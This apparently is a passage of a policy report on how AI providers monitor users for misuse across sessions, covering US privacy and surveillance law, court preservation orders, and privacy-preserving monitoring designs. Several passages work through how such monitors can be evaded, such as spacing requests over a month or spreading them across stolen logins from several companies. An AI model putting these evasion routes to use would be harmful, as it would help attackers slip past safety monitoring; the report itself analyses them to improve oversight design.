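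States have similar powers over deceptive practices. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear in one such investigation. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight other attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before the FTC's subpoenas became public.

Around twenty states also have general privacy laws. California's is among the strictest and, unlike most of the others, protects employees. A business there must disclose how long it intends to keep each category of personal data, or how it decides this, and may not keep the data longer than is reasonably necessary for the disclosed purpose. The administrator could ask the responsible business to delete her sessions, but the business could refuse if it needed them for "security and integrity", which includes detecting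 security incidents and resisting malicious or illegal actions. Virginia and many other states have similar exceptions.

California's exception applies only as far as the use is reasonably necessary and proportionate, so a provider would face some of the same questions about a 30-day period as in Europe. The state's authorities would have to raise them, because individuals can sue under this law only over certain data breaches.

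Narrower state laws can be more demanding. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face, and people can sue over violations. This could affect identity checks that use a selfie. California's wiretapping law requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation. Google's AI handled customer-service calls for other companies, and in 2025 a federal judge let a case under that law proceed against Google because it could allegedly use the calls for its own purposes. A provider that supplies the model for another company's app might face a similar claim if it links the app's conversations for its own monitoring.

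### Giving conversations to others

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect communications that the Constitution might not, as the Congressional Research Service (2022) explains. The Act regulates companies that transmit messages or provide storage and computer processing to the public. If the Act covers AI providers, it has roughly the following effect.

| Who wants the information | Text of a conversation | Account details, such as a name or payment record |
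|---|---|---|
| The provider's own reviewers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Another AI company | With consent, or if necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property | Allowed |
| Police, in an emergency | The provider may disclose it | The provider may disclose them |
| Police, otherwise | In practice, a warrant | A subpoena or court order, depending on the detail |
| Somebody suing the user | A subpoena is not enough | Allowed |

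Based on the second row, a provider that bans the intruder could give a competitor his name and card details without breaking this Act, but it would need a stronger reason to share his prompts.

The Act lets a provider make an emergency disclosure if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It does not require the provider to disclose, so the company largely chooses its own threshold. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* reports that a Florida woman was charged in October 2026 after Anthropic's system flagged her conversations for human review and the company contacted the police. According to Сега's *Разговорите с ChatGPT могат да стигнат до съда*, a Bulgarian news report, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a man who had described plans to hurt his former girlfriend, and a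 court later convicted him.

The exception suits urgent threats better than old ones. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's government asked OpenAI to re-examine past flagged messages. A provider that did this with a year of flagged messages from American users would struggle to argue that most of them required disclosure without delay.

This exception also fits the freight company badly, because a plan to break into an office network may not endanger anyone's life. Another exception lets providers report evidence of a crime to the police if they obtained it inadvertently, but a cross-session monitor is designed to find such evidence. The provider could instead rely on consent in its terms of service, argue that it was protecting its own property, or wait for a warrant.

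### Whether the Act covers chatbots

All of this depends on a 1986 law applying to conversations with a machine. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that it does in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no human is on the other end. They have also counted search queries and entries in web forms as "contents". On this view, prompts and the model's replies are contents too.

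Pfefferkorn finds some support in the fact that a federal agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025. She concedes that the agent may simply have reused a template for email cases.

Opponents of monitoring can also argue that users lose part of the Act's protection against disclosure when an AI company has broad permission to monitor them. For companies that provide storage or computer processing, the protection in *§ 2702* of the U.S. Code applies only if the provider is not authorised to access the contents for services other than storage or processing. A provider whose terms let it read conversations to train models or study misuse may have that authority. In 2024, a California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta, and the state's Supreme Court then took up the case. An AI company could reply that checking for misuse is part of running the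 processing service.

The dispute matters most in civil cases. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Act probably prevents litigants from subpoenaing OpenAI for a user's chats, so they would have to ask the user instead. But in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to give a man's chat logs to the lawyers of a woman who feared he would attack her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She was suing OpenAI itself, and the judge acted at an emergency hearing, so the order is weak evidence of how courts will interpret the Act.

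### When the police want a history

The Fourth Amendment restricts only government searches, so it does not apply when a provider searches the administrator's history for its own reasons, however intrusive the search. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the police may then repeat the provider's search without a warrant if they go no further than the provider did.

Under *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the police can see more without a warrant if a reviewer has read the flagged text than if only software has flagged it. In that case, Google's software had matched a user's email attachments to known child abuse images, but no Google employee had opened the files. A federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open them. Some other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases.

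The Fourth Amendment applies to a private company's search if the company acts as an agent of the government. Courts commonly ask whether officials knew of the search and encouraged it, and whether the company meant to help them or had its own reasons. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Amendment to drug tests by private railways, including tests that federal rules authorised but did not require, because the government had strongly encouraged them. A provider that monitors to protect its business can argue strongly that it is not a government agent. Its argument would be weaker if officials told it which subjects to search for, or if a law required cross-session monitoring.

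Even when the government demands the records, it can invoke the *third-party doctrine*, which holds that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976. Taken literally, it would leave every stored prompt without constitutional protection.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police had obtained 127 days of records showing which masts a suspect's mobile phone had used. The Court held that this was a search, because the records gave "an intimate window into a person's life" and people don't really choose to share them, since carrying a phone is part of ordinary life. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) stresses that the Court called its decision narrow and left the doctrine in place.

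In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court went further. Police investigating a robbery had used a warrant to make Google search its location records for phones near the scene. The government argued that users had chosen to turn on location tracking and that the police had taken only a short period of data. The Court rejected both arguments and held that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone. It compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even if Google stores them. It left open whether the warrant was valid.

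That reasoning fits a chat history well, but the decision concerns location data. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) advises lawyers to combine the decision with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which an appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails held by a provider. EFF, a digital rights group, also argues that the government needs a warrant to obtain chat logs. Panellists in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* warned that a court might protect users less if several agents or plug-ins from other companies had access to their data.

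In *Warshak*, the court suggested that customers might lose their reasonable expectation of privacy if a provider announced that it would audit, inspect and monitor their emails. A monitoring policy written in sweeping terms could therefore help the police argue that they need no warrant. A precise policy that limits human review to certain flags would leave users in a stronger position.

Investigators already seem to seek warrants. Pfefferkorn notes that OpenAI requires a warrant or an equivalent before it gives American police the content of conversations, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders. OpenAI received 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 cases, according to Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts*. The number of requests nearly doubled in the next six months.

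### Searching for a prompt instead of a person

Police can also start with a prompt and ask who wrote it. In 2025, investigators in a child exploitation case knew a suspect only by his online username. He had told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The agents obtained a warrant that identified him by that prompt and the reply and required OpenAI to hand over his name, internet addresses and session histories for the month, the Congressional Research Service reports.

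This warrant sought one person, but a broader one might demand the names of everyone who asked about a certain poison, including crime writers as well as any murderer. In 2024, an appeals court held that the kind of location warrant later at issue in *Chatrie* was an unconstitutional general warrant, and a broad search of prompts would invite the same objection. As of May 2026, no federal court had issued a binding ruling on such searches of chatbot records.

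An index that links requests by content, like TwinGate's, would make such searches easier if the provider could trace the entries to accounts. Demand for these searches could grow quickly, as it did at Google, which received 982 location warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Google moved the location records to users' devices in July 2025 and has told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer such warrants.

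### Whether chats are privileged

Most rulings on chat logs so far concern legal confidentiality. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, a defendant had used Claude to work through possible charges and defences. A federal judge in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' preparatory work covered the chats. According to National Law Review's *When AI Becomes the Third Party*, he reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the chats were not confidential, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect and retain them and to make certain disclosures.

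A federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT exchanges of a woman representing herself, treating the chatbot as a tool. Then in June, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for an OpenAI user's records on similar grounds, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). The same month, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant to OpenAI for a fraud defendant's chats but let him claim privilege over particular items later, Suarez and Mieczkowski report. A person's protection can therefore depend on which court hears the case, whether a lawyer told them to use the chatbot, and who is asking for the records.

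### Why ZDR has an exception for child abuse images

Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. Since 2024, they have also had to preserve the contents of a report for a year. The law explicitly does not require them to monitor users or search for such material. If it did, defendants could argue that providers were acting as agents of the government and searching without a warrant, and courts might exclude the evidence.

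A provider can still choose to search, and must then report whatever it discovers. It cannot check, report or preserve an image it has already deleted. OpenAI therefore keeps images that its systems flag as potential abuse material, even for customers with zero data retention, so that people can review and report them.

OpenAI keeps an image when software flags it, before anyone has confirmed the suspicion, so the exception can also expose innocent pictures. In 2022, the New York Times reported that Google had closed a father's account after he photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. The exception is narrow, but Congress could require providers to report other things, such as plans to build biological weapons, and providers might then need more exceptions to ZDR.

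### The New York Times orders

The largest change to a provider's retention period so far came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had used its articles to train models and that ChatGPT reproduced them. Other publishers brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted users' conversations as evidence of what ChatGPT had produced, and complained that OpenAI was deleting many of them.

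In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything and asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI was reluctant, citing users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws". On 13 May, Wang ordered the company to preserve and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

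OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already held tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing useful. Wang rejected the request on 16 May. She pointed out, as she had in January, that somebody who had used ChatGPT to get round the Times' paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. The deleted chats would then differ from the rest, and a sample of the rest would be misleading. The case for keeping everyone's records to detect misuse rests on similar reasoning.

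Willison writes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and business customers' API outputs that OpenAI normally kept for 30 days. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections and suggested that its user agreement already allowed it to retain data for a legal process, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. OpenAI had therefore kept to its terms, although many users probably expected their data to be deleted within 30 days.

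OpenAI and the publishers later agreed to end the duty to keep preserving data as of 26 September 2025, 136 days after the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts associated with about 90 website domains listed by the publishers, wherever the requests came from. OpenAI could therefore still hold a chat that someone in Chicago deleted in May 2025 long after its 30 days had passed, but it no longer had to keep a similar chat from Dublin.

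A separate dispute concerned conversations OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. The publishers asked for a random sample of 20 million consumer chats, with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats involving the publishers' work, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he held that no applicable authority required the court to choose the least burdensome method.

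Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but considered them adequately protected. According to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, his reasons were the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material. Users can sometimes be identified even without those details, but a random sample of separate chats exposes less than complete histories would.

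He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped telephone calls, because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. Six months later, the Supreme Court refused in *Chatrie* to treat that kind of sharing as giving up privacy. *Chatrie* concerns government searches and does not overturn a ruling on evidence in a civil case, but the Court's view of what users choose is hard to reconcile with his.

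In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied violating the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). By 2 November, the main copyright claims were awaiting a decision without a full trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A provider can therefore face complaints from users that it keeps too much data and from opponents in court that it deletes too much.

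A court can therefore extend a stated retention period, even in a case unrelated to misuse or to the people whose records it affects. A company may also have to preserve relevant records without an order once it expects a lawsuit. A shorter retention period means that less text exists when that duty begins.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that OpenAI said the 2025 order did not affect ZDR customers because it never had their data. This protection is strong for past conversations but may be weaker for future ones. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court ordered the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to start preserving data that had existed only briefly in its servers' working memory. A court could try to impose a similar order on an AI provider. It is also unsettled whether a lawsuit against the provider could reach logs in a customer's own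 storage.

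## Choosing a design that exposes less

Courts, thieves and curious employees can obtain old conversations only if somebody has kept them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a system that looks for misuse across sessions without giving the company's staff readable text, and other designs keep less text. A buyer can compare these designs by asking who stores the text, who holds the decryption keys, what software reads the text, what information leaves the store and who acts on an alert. The table lists the answers for both companies' systems and for the 30-day rule of June 2026 that prompted them.

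| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI), customer's storage | Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer | OpenAI, in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer manages its own | The customer | The customer | The customer |
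| What software reads it | Automated safety systems | Anthropic's monitor, which some cloud companies operate | OpenAI's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems |
| What leaves the store | Flagged text, for approved reviewers | A case file for the customer, an alert and metadata for Anthropic | A full alert for the customer, category and severity for OpenAI | A full alert for the customer, category and severity for OpenAI |
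| Who acts on an alert | The provider | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic | The customer investigates, OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer investigates, OpenAI decides on enforcement |

### A request under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta on 23 November. If the freight company qualifies, its administrator's Monday question and the model's reply go to storage in the company's own cloud account. The temporary copies are deleted promptly, as Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The company must keep the stored text for 30 days. It holds the encryption keys, decides who may open the records and keeps its own log of who does.

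Her Thursday question takes the same route. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service then runs Anthropic's software, which carries out "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored text. Pogorelec reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the whole data flow stays in its environment.

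If a scan connects the two questions, the system creates a *Safety Case*. It lists the category of suspected harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but contains no prompts or responses. The freight company's security team uses the ID numbers to find the transcripts in its own storage, reads them and reports back to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform, the team has seven calendar days to respond.

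The security team can judge the case better than Anthropic could because it can look for the maintenance order, ask the administrator what she was doing on Thursday, and check whether someone signed in with her password from an unfamiliar device.

The change is less clearly an improvement for the administrator herself. If her employer previously had ZDR, nobody had to keep a copy of her questions. Now a copy stays for 30 days in storage her employer controls, and the employer could keep it longer or read it for other reasons. Anthropic can still call the system ZDR because the term covers only what the provider keeps. An employer can reduce the privacy risk by letting its security team open only the transcripts that a Safety Case lists, and by deleting everything else on day 30.

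The 30 days are also only the storage period. Anthropic's September announcement described scans of "a rolling window of traffic", but Help Net Security pointed out that the company did not give the window's length. If the software scans only the last seven days, the other 23 days of text would be used only to investigate alerts. Customer-held storage could help settle this, because a storage log normally records each file that a program opens. A customer could compare those entries with the files' dates to learn how old the text used by the monitor is. A few large customers could together produce evidence about the retention period that no provider has published.

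According to Abdullahi, the system doesn't cover uploads through Anthropic's file service, results of batch jobs, the containers in which Claude runs code, or session data from the agents that Anthropic hosts. Workspaces set up for American health-privacy rules can't use it at all. The gap for hosted agents is the most awkward, because an agent can carry out many small steps of an attack without a person typing each one.

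AWS offers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to customers eligible for EFS until 31 December 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. After that, AWS will keep all traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. This could include text from eligible businesses that have not arranged their own storage by the deadline.

### What Anthropic itself receives

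In September, Anthropic wrote that flags would go directly to the customer, whose people would "take it from there". It did not mention receiving an alert itself. In November, however, Metz reported that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the related data, and Abdullahi wrote that Anthropic receives "monitoring metadata".

The addition makes sense, because under the September description a customer itself planning an attack could have thrown the Safety Case away without Anthropic learning of it. The addition also gives Anthropic a record that a named business had a suspected incident, along with its type and date. A bank's opponents in a lawsuit might want that record, and they could try to get it from Anthropic instead of the bank.

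How much the alert reveals depends on what "metadata" includes. A category and a case number disclose little about any employee, but account identifiers and times would show which employee came under suspicion and when she works. Before signing, a customer should ask Anthropic for the complete list of fields and how long it keeps them.

### A request under Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. For zero data retention (ZDR) customers, the text stays in infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the monitoring software in both versions discards the data after analysis and keeps only narrow signals about any abuse it detects.

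If the freight company used this system, its security team would receive the full alert about Monday and Thursday, while OpenAI would learn only something like "cyberattack, high severity". Such a signal carries very little information. With eight categories and four levels of severity, for example, an alert could take 32 different values, so it would carry at most

log₂ 32 = 5 bits,

about as much as one letter of the alphabet. Nobody could reconstruct her questions from that. But OpenAI also has to know which customer the alert concerns, and alerts add up. Ten alerts about dangerous biology in one week would suggest what a small drug company was working on.

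OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the customer, so it may have to act on evidence it can't read. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that the company had given few details about how it would handle false positives. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of a bank's 200,000 employees each month, the bank's staff would have about 200 false alarms to clear, which would take 33 hours at ten minutes each. OpenAI would see 200 labels identical to those for real attacks. It could make better decisions if it compared each customer's alerts with its size and line of business, and if customers reported which alerts were wrong. Anthropic requires customers to report this, although a busy security team may mark every case as harmless.

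The version with OpenAI's storage depends on how the keys work. In a common arrangement, the provider encrypts each record with its own data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key in the customer's key service. To read the record, a monitor must send a request to unlock the data key to the service, which logs the request and can refuse it. A thief who copied OpenAI's storage would get only encrypted text, and so would a court that ordered OpenAI to hand over what it held, unless OpenAI could also make the key service unlock it. But the monitor has the readable text during a scan. In September, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* observed that neither company had explained how its software reads data the company claims it cannot see.

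OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, but none appears to be public as of early December. The rollout did begin in September, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI presented the system at its developer conference on 29 September as part of a package called Private Intelligence. Customers can therefore use the system before outsiders can check how it works. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the design entirely feasible because security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation, but he sees verification as the hard part.

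### Private Inference: hiding text while the model works on it

Encryption normally protects text in storage and as it crosses a network. But the model needs readable text to produce an answer, so the prompt appears unencrypted in the memory of the provider's computers, where an administrator with enough access could copy it. OpenAI's Private Inference is meant to close this gap. Sam Altman announced on 25 November 2026 that some customers were testing an early (alpha) version.

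One design relies on *confidential computing*, in which the processor creates an isolated environment and encrypts that environment's memory. Other software on the same machine can't read that memory, even if the machine's owner controls the operating system. Apple uses a similar approach for Siri requests that it processes in the cloud.

A customer also needs evidence that its prompt will reach such an environment and that the right program is running there, which *attestation* provides. Before the freight company's software sends anything, it requests this evidence from the environment. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The freight company's software checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved versions. If both checks pass, it encrypts the administrator's question so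 that only this environment can decrypt it. Changing a single line of the program would change the hash, and the software would not send the question.

Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to verify that the program is harmless. An approved monitor could be allowed to send whole conversations to OpenAI's staff, and its hash would still match. Customers could rule this out by inspecting the program, but a provider has good reason to keep its detection methods secret from attackers, who may also be customers.

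One way around this is to split the program in two. The detector stays secret, and its only connection to the outside is a small gate that passes on only a category and a severity. Anyone can read the gate's code. Customers would then need to trust the gate and the detector's isolation, without knowing how the detector works. Neither company has said that it builds its monitor this way.

The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which a person with physical access to a server attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to its memory and extracted attestation keys. Outside attackers rarely have physical access, but whoever runs the data centre does. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious employee without physical access to the servers, but less well against a determined operator.

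Other difficulties come from everyday operation. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on this infrastructure, names appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. If a provider changes its monitor every week, the hash changes too, so customers must either approve each version or trust somebody to do it for them. When an agent causes damage, the engineers investigating may be unable to read what it did.

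OpenAI's Private Inference would not detect misuse by itself. If OpenAI can't see the text while the model processes it, a monitor that looks across sessions must also run in a protected environment and keep its memory encrypted between runs. It is unknown how OpenAI will do this. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that the company had not disclosed the technical method, the participating customers, the launch date or the price.

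### Where customer-held designs can fail

In all these designs, software that the provider wrote reads the customer's text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it". An update could make the monitor report more, and a government could demand that the monitor search for something new. With customer-held storage, the customer can at least record what the monitor opens and cut off its access, though the customer might then lose access to the model.

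The customer may also be the attacker. The Iranian operator in Anthropic's September report had 16 single-person organisations. If he had qualified for customer-held storage, the alerts meant for each organisation's security team would have gone to him, warning him early that he had been detected. Eligibility checks keep out many such people. The provider also gets its own alert, which helps it catch some of the rest, but it can't tell whether a customer's explanation is false without seeing the text. After repeated serious alerts, a provider could require the customer to share the flagged passages or be suspended. Honest customers would then lose some confidentiality if the monitor repeatedly flagged them by mistake.

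An honest customer can still ignore an alert. EFS makes the customer responsible for storage, access rules and investigations. A freight company may have only one person to do all of this, and that person may be the subject of the alert. If a monitor catches half of all attacks and customers deal with 60% of the alerts in time, the system stops 30% of attacks. The seven-day limit gives an intruder a week to continue unless the security team acts sooner or another safeguard blocks the attack. Gogia thinks zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

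A monitor confined to one customer's storage can also miss misuse spread across several customers. Suppose an intruder has stolen logins from five companies and spreads ten requests evenly among them. The ten requests form 45 pairs, but only five of those pairs lie within a single company's storage. If one particular pair reveals the plan, the monitor will probably never check both requests together. This limitation matters most for stolen business logins, which Anthropic gives as a main reason for looking across sessions. It matters less when attackers open ordinary accounts, because the provider holds those records itself and can link them.

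Providers can recover part of what they lose. Alerts from several customers that arrive on the same night and concern the same type of attack may have a common source. *Private set intersection* lets two parties find the items that appear on both of their lists without revealing the others, so it could show that two companies had seen the same suspicious server address. It works well for exact matches like addresses but poorly for questions that an attacker can reword. Sharing embeddings would handle rewording better, but much more of each company's text would leave its storage.

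As of early September 2026, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Such evaluations can show whether a monitor catches misuse, but checking whether staff can access the text requires a security audit of the keys, the software and the alerts. An auditor could, for example, place a distinctive sentence in a test customer's prompts, trigger an alert and then search the provider's logs, backups and staff tools for that sentence. The auditor should repeat the test after major updates because a clean result applies only to the version tested.

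### Who can get these protections

Both systems are available only to some organisations, and not to consumers. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the page where businesses apply, says that filling in the form does not guarantee access, so the freight company might be turned down. In September, Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reported that the June rule still applied to Anthropic's customers outside the enterprise programme.

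The reasons for this are practical as well as commercial. A consumer has no cloud account ready to receive the records, no key service and no security team to read a Safety Case. If she is the only user, an alert about her would go to her. Private Inference could suit consumers better, because software on a phone can check an attestation without the owner's help. Its project lead, whom IT之家 identifies only as Shekar, called the November test a first step towards private intelligence for everyone, but the test is open to a small number of businesses. In the meantime, the most a provider can do for consumers is keep less of what they type.

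### Keeping scores or summaries instead of text

No monitor can connect Monday with Thursday without remembering something about Monday. But it doesn't have to remember the full text.

The smallest useful memory is one number per user. Each new request adds its suspicion score *s*, and the earlier total fades with time:

new total = old total × 2^(−*t*/*h*) + *s*,

where *t* is the number of days since the last request and *h* is the number of days in which the total falls by half. Suppose *h* is seven days, the intruder's Monday question scores 0.4 and his Thursday question scores 0.5. By Thursday the 0.4 has faded to 0.3, so his total is 0.8. If the provider investigates anyone above 0.75, it catches him after deleting every word he wrote. If he waits 31 days between the questions, his total reaches only about 0.52 and he gets through.

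This works badly for the administrator. If she asks one mildly suspicious question a day, each scoring 0.2, her total settles at about 2.1, more than twice the intruder's. A running total mostly measures how much security work somebody does. It also can't reflect that two particular questions are more worrying together than apart. The provider could compare her with her own usual level, but her high scores would then help hide an intruder who steals her login.

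Storing more about each request solves some of these problems and makes the records more revealing.

| What the provider keeps | What it shows about Monday and Thursday | What a thief would learn about the administrator |
|---|---|---|
| A suspicion score | That both requests were somewhat suspicious | That software once distrusted her |
| A subject label | That one user asked about software flaws and remote access | Her fields of interest |
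| An embedding | That the requests fit a known pattern, if the system has learned it | Possibly much of what she typed |
| A short summary | What she wanted to know each time | The gist of each session, including any mistakes in the summary |
| The full text | Everything she asked, with the surrounding conversation | Everything she asked, with the surrounding conversation |

Text can sometimes be recovered from its embedding, even though an embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues trained a model to do this, and it recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly two dozen words) exactly. A provider that keeps embeddings should therefore protect them as carefully as the prompts themselves, rather than treat them as anonymous.

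Summaries are the most practical compromise when a person has to review the case. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises individual interactions and then combines the summaries. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* lists it as a way to detect large-scale harms such as influence operations, where each post looks ordinary but the volume reveals the operation. A reviewer can read one paragraph about an account instead of 200 conversations. She also need not read about the user's divorce or illness, provided the summariser is instructed to omit everything irrelevant to misuse.

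But a summary can be misleading, and the error is hard to detect once the text is deleted. Summarizing the administrator's Thursday question as "User asked how to avoid security alarms" would be damaging, and she couldn't prove later that she had asked which tools *detect* an intruder. A provider can guard against this by keeping the text for a few days after writing the summary and notifying her of any serious flag within that time. On consumer plans, the user's own chat history can serve the same purpose, since it stays in her account until she deletes it.

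Scores and summaries also need their own deletion dates. They take up so little space that a provider saves almost no money by deleting them, and Anthropic already allows itself to keep safety scores for seven years. A monitor that deletes prompts after an hour but keeps a suspicion score for seven years may do more lasting harm to someone it misjudges than one that keeps both for 30 days.

### Looking at groups instead of people

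A provider can also analyse what large numbers of users do without building a history for any of them. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. A Claude model first extracts a few features from each conversation, such as the task and the language, and writes a short summary that leaves out identifying details. Clio then converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones. A model gives each group a title and a description, and the system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse from broad subjects to narrow ones.

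Clio uses two filters to protect individuals. It first drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, since a topic that only three people discuss might identify them. A model then reads the remaining descriptions and removes those that still reveal something private.

In Anthropic's test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed how common each topic was with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also had a model rate how much private information remained at each stage. Such information was fairly common in the original conversations and very rare in the final descriptions. Because Claude models did both the summarising and much of the checking, an identifying detail that they fail to flag could remain through every stage.

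Clio has uncovered misuse that no single conversation showed. In one case, a network of automated accounts used similarly structured prompts to produce spam meant to raise websites' search rankings. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but the pattern across the accounts did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Grouping conversations also revealed that Anthropic's classifiers sometimes flagged harmless material, such as fights in fantasy role-playing games.

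The minimum group size also hides some of the most serious misuse. A spam network with hundreds of accounts forms its own group, but five intruders who ask about remote access are grouped with thousands of administrators. A lone person who asks about a rare pathogen may belong to a group so small that Clio drops it. A lower minimum would expose more of these cases, but also more innocent people with unusual jobs or illnesses.

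A provider can learn little about one account from its membership in a group, even a plainly suspicious one. If 90% of the accounts in a group send spam, a provider that bans the whole group also bans the other 10%. To tell the spammers from the rest, it has to identify and examine each account, which requires the linking and reading that grouping had avoided. Anthropic let a limited number of authorised staff use Clio to enforce its rules against individual accounts, but did not let Clio's results trigger penalties automatically.

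Better privacy technology can't remove this limit. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would have been nearly as likely without any one person's data. If *D* and *D*′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's records, then for every set of possible results *S*, the system *M* must satisfy

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*).

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Clio does not offer differential privacy, but Google researchers built a similar system, Urania, that does. With ε = 0.1, the result can change the odds of any claim about one person's records by at most about 11%, even for an observer who knows everyone else's records. If the observer thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone was an intruder, the result could raise it to only about 1.1 in 1,000. The guarantee protects the intruder as well as the administrator, so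 any result that could establish that someone is an intruder would violate it.

Group analysis is therefore most useful when the remedy doesn't depend on who the users are. If Clio shows that a new way of splitting requests is spreading, the provider can change the model's answers for everyone. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how the company's safeguards staff take harmful outputs they detect to the teams that train the model. Investigators can also use a group to choose which subject to examine more closely, and link accounts only for that subject. Somebody still has to look at the freight company administrator's requests to decide whether she should lose her account.

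## Weighing detection against privacy

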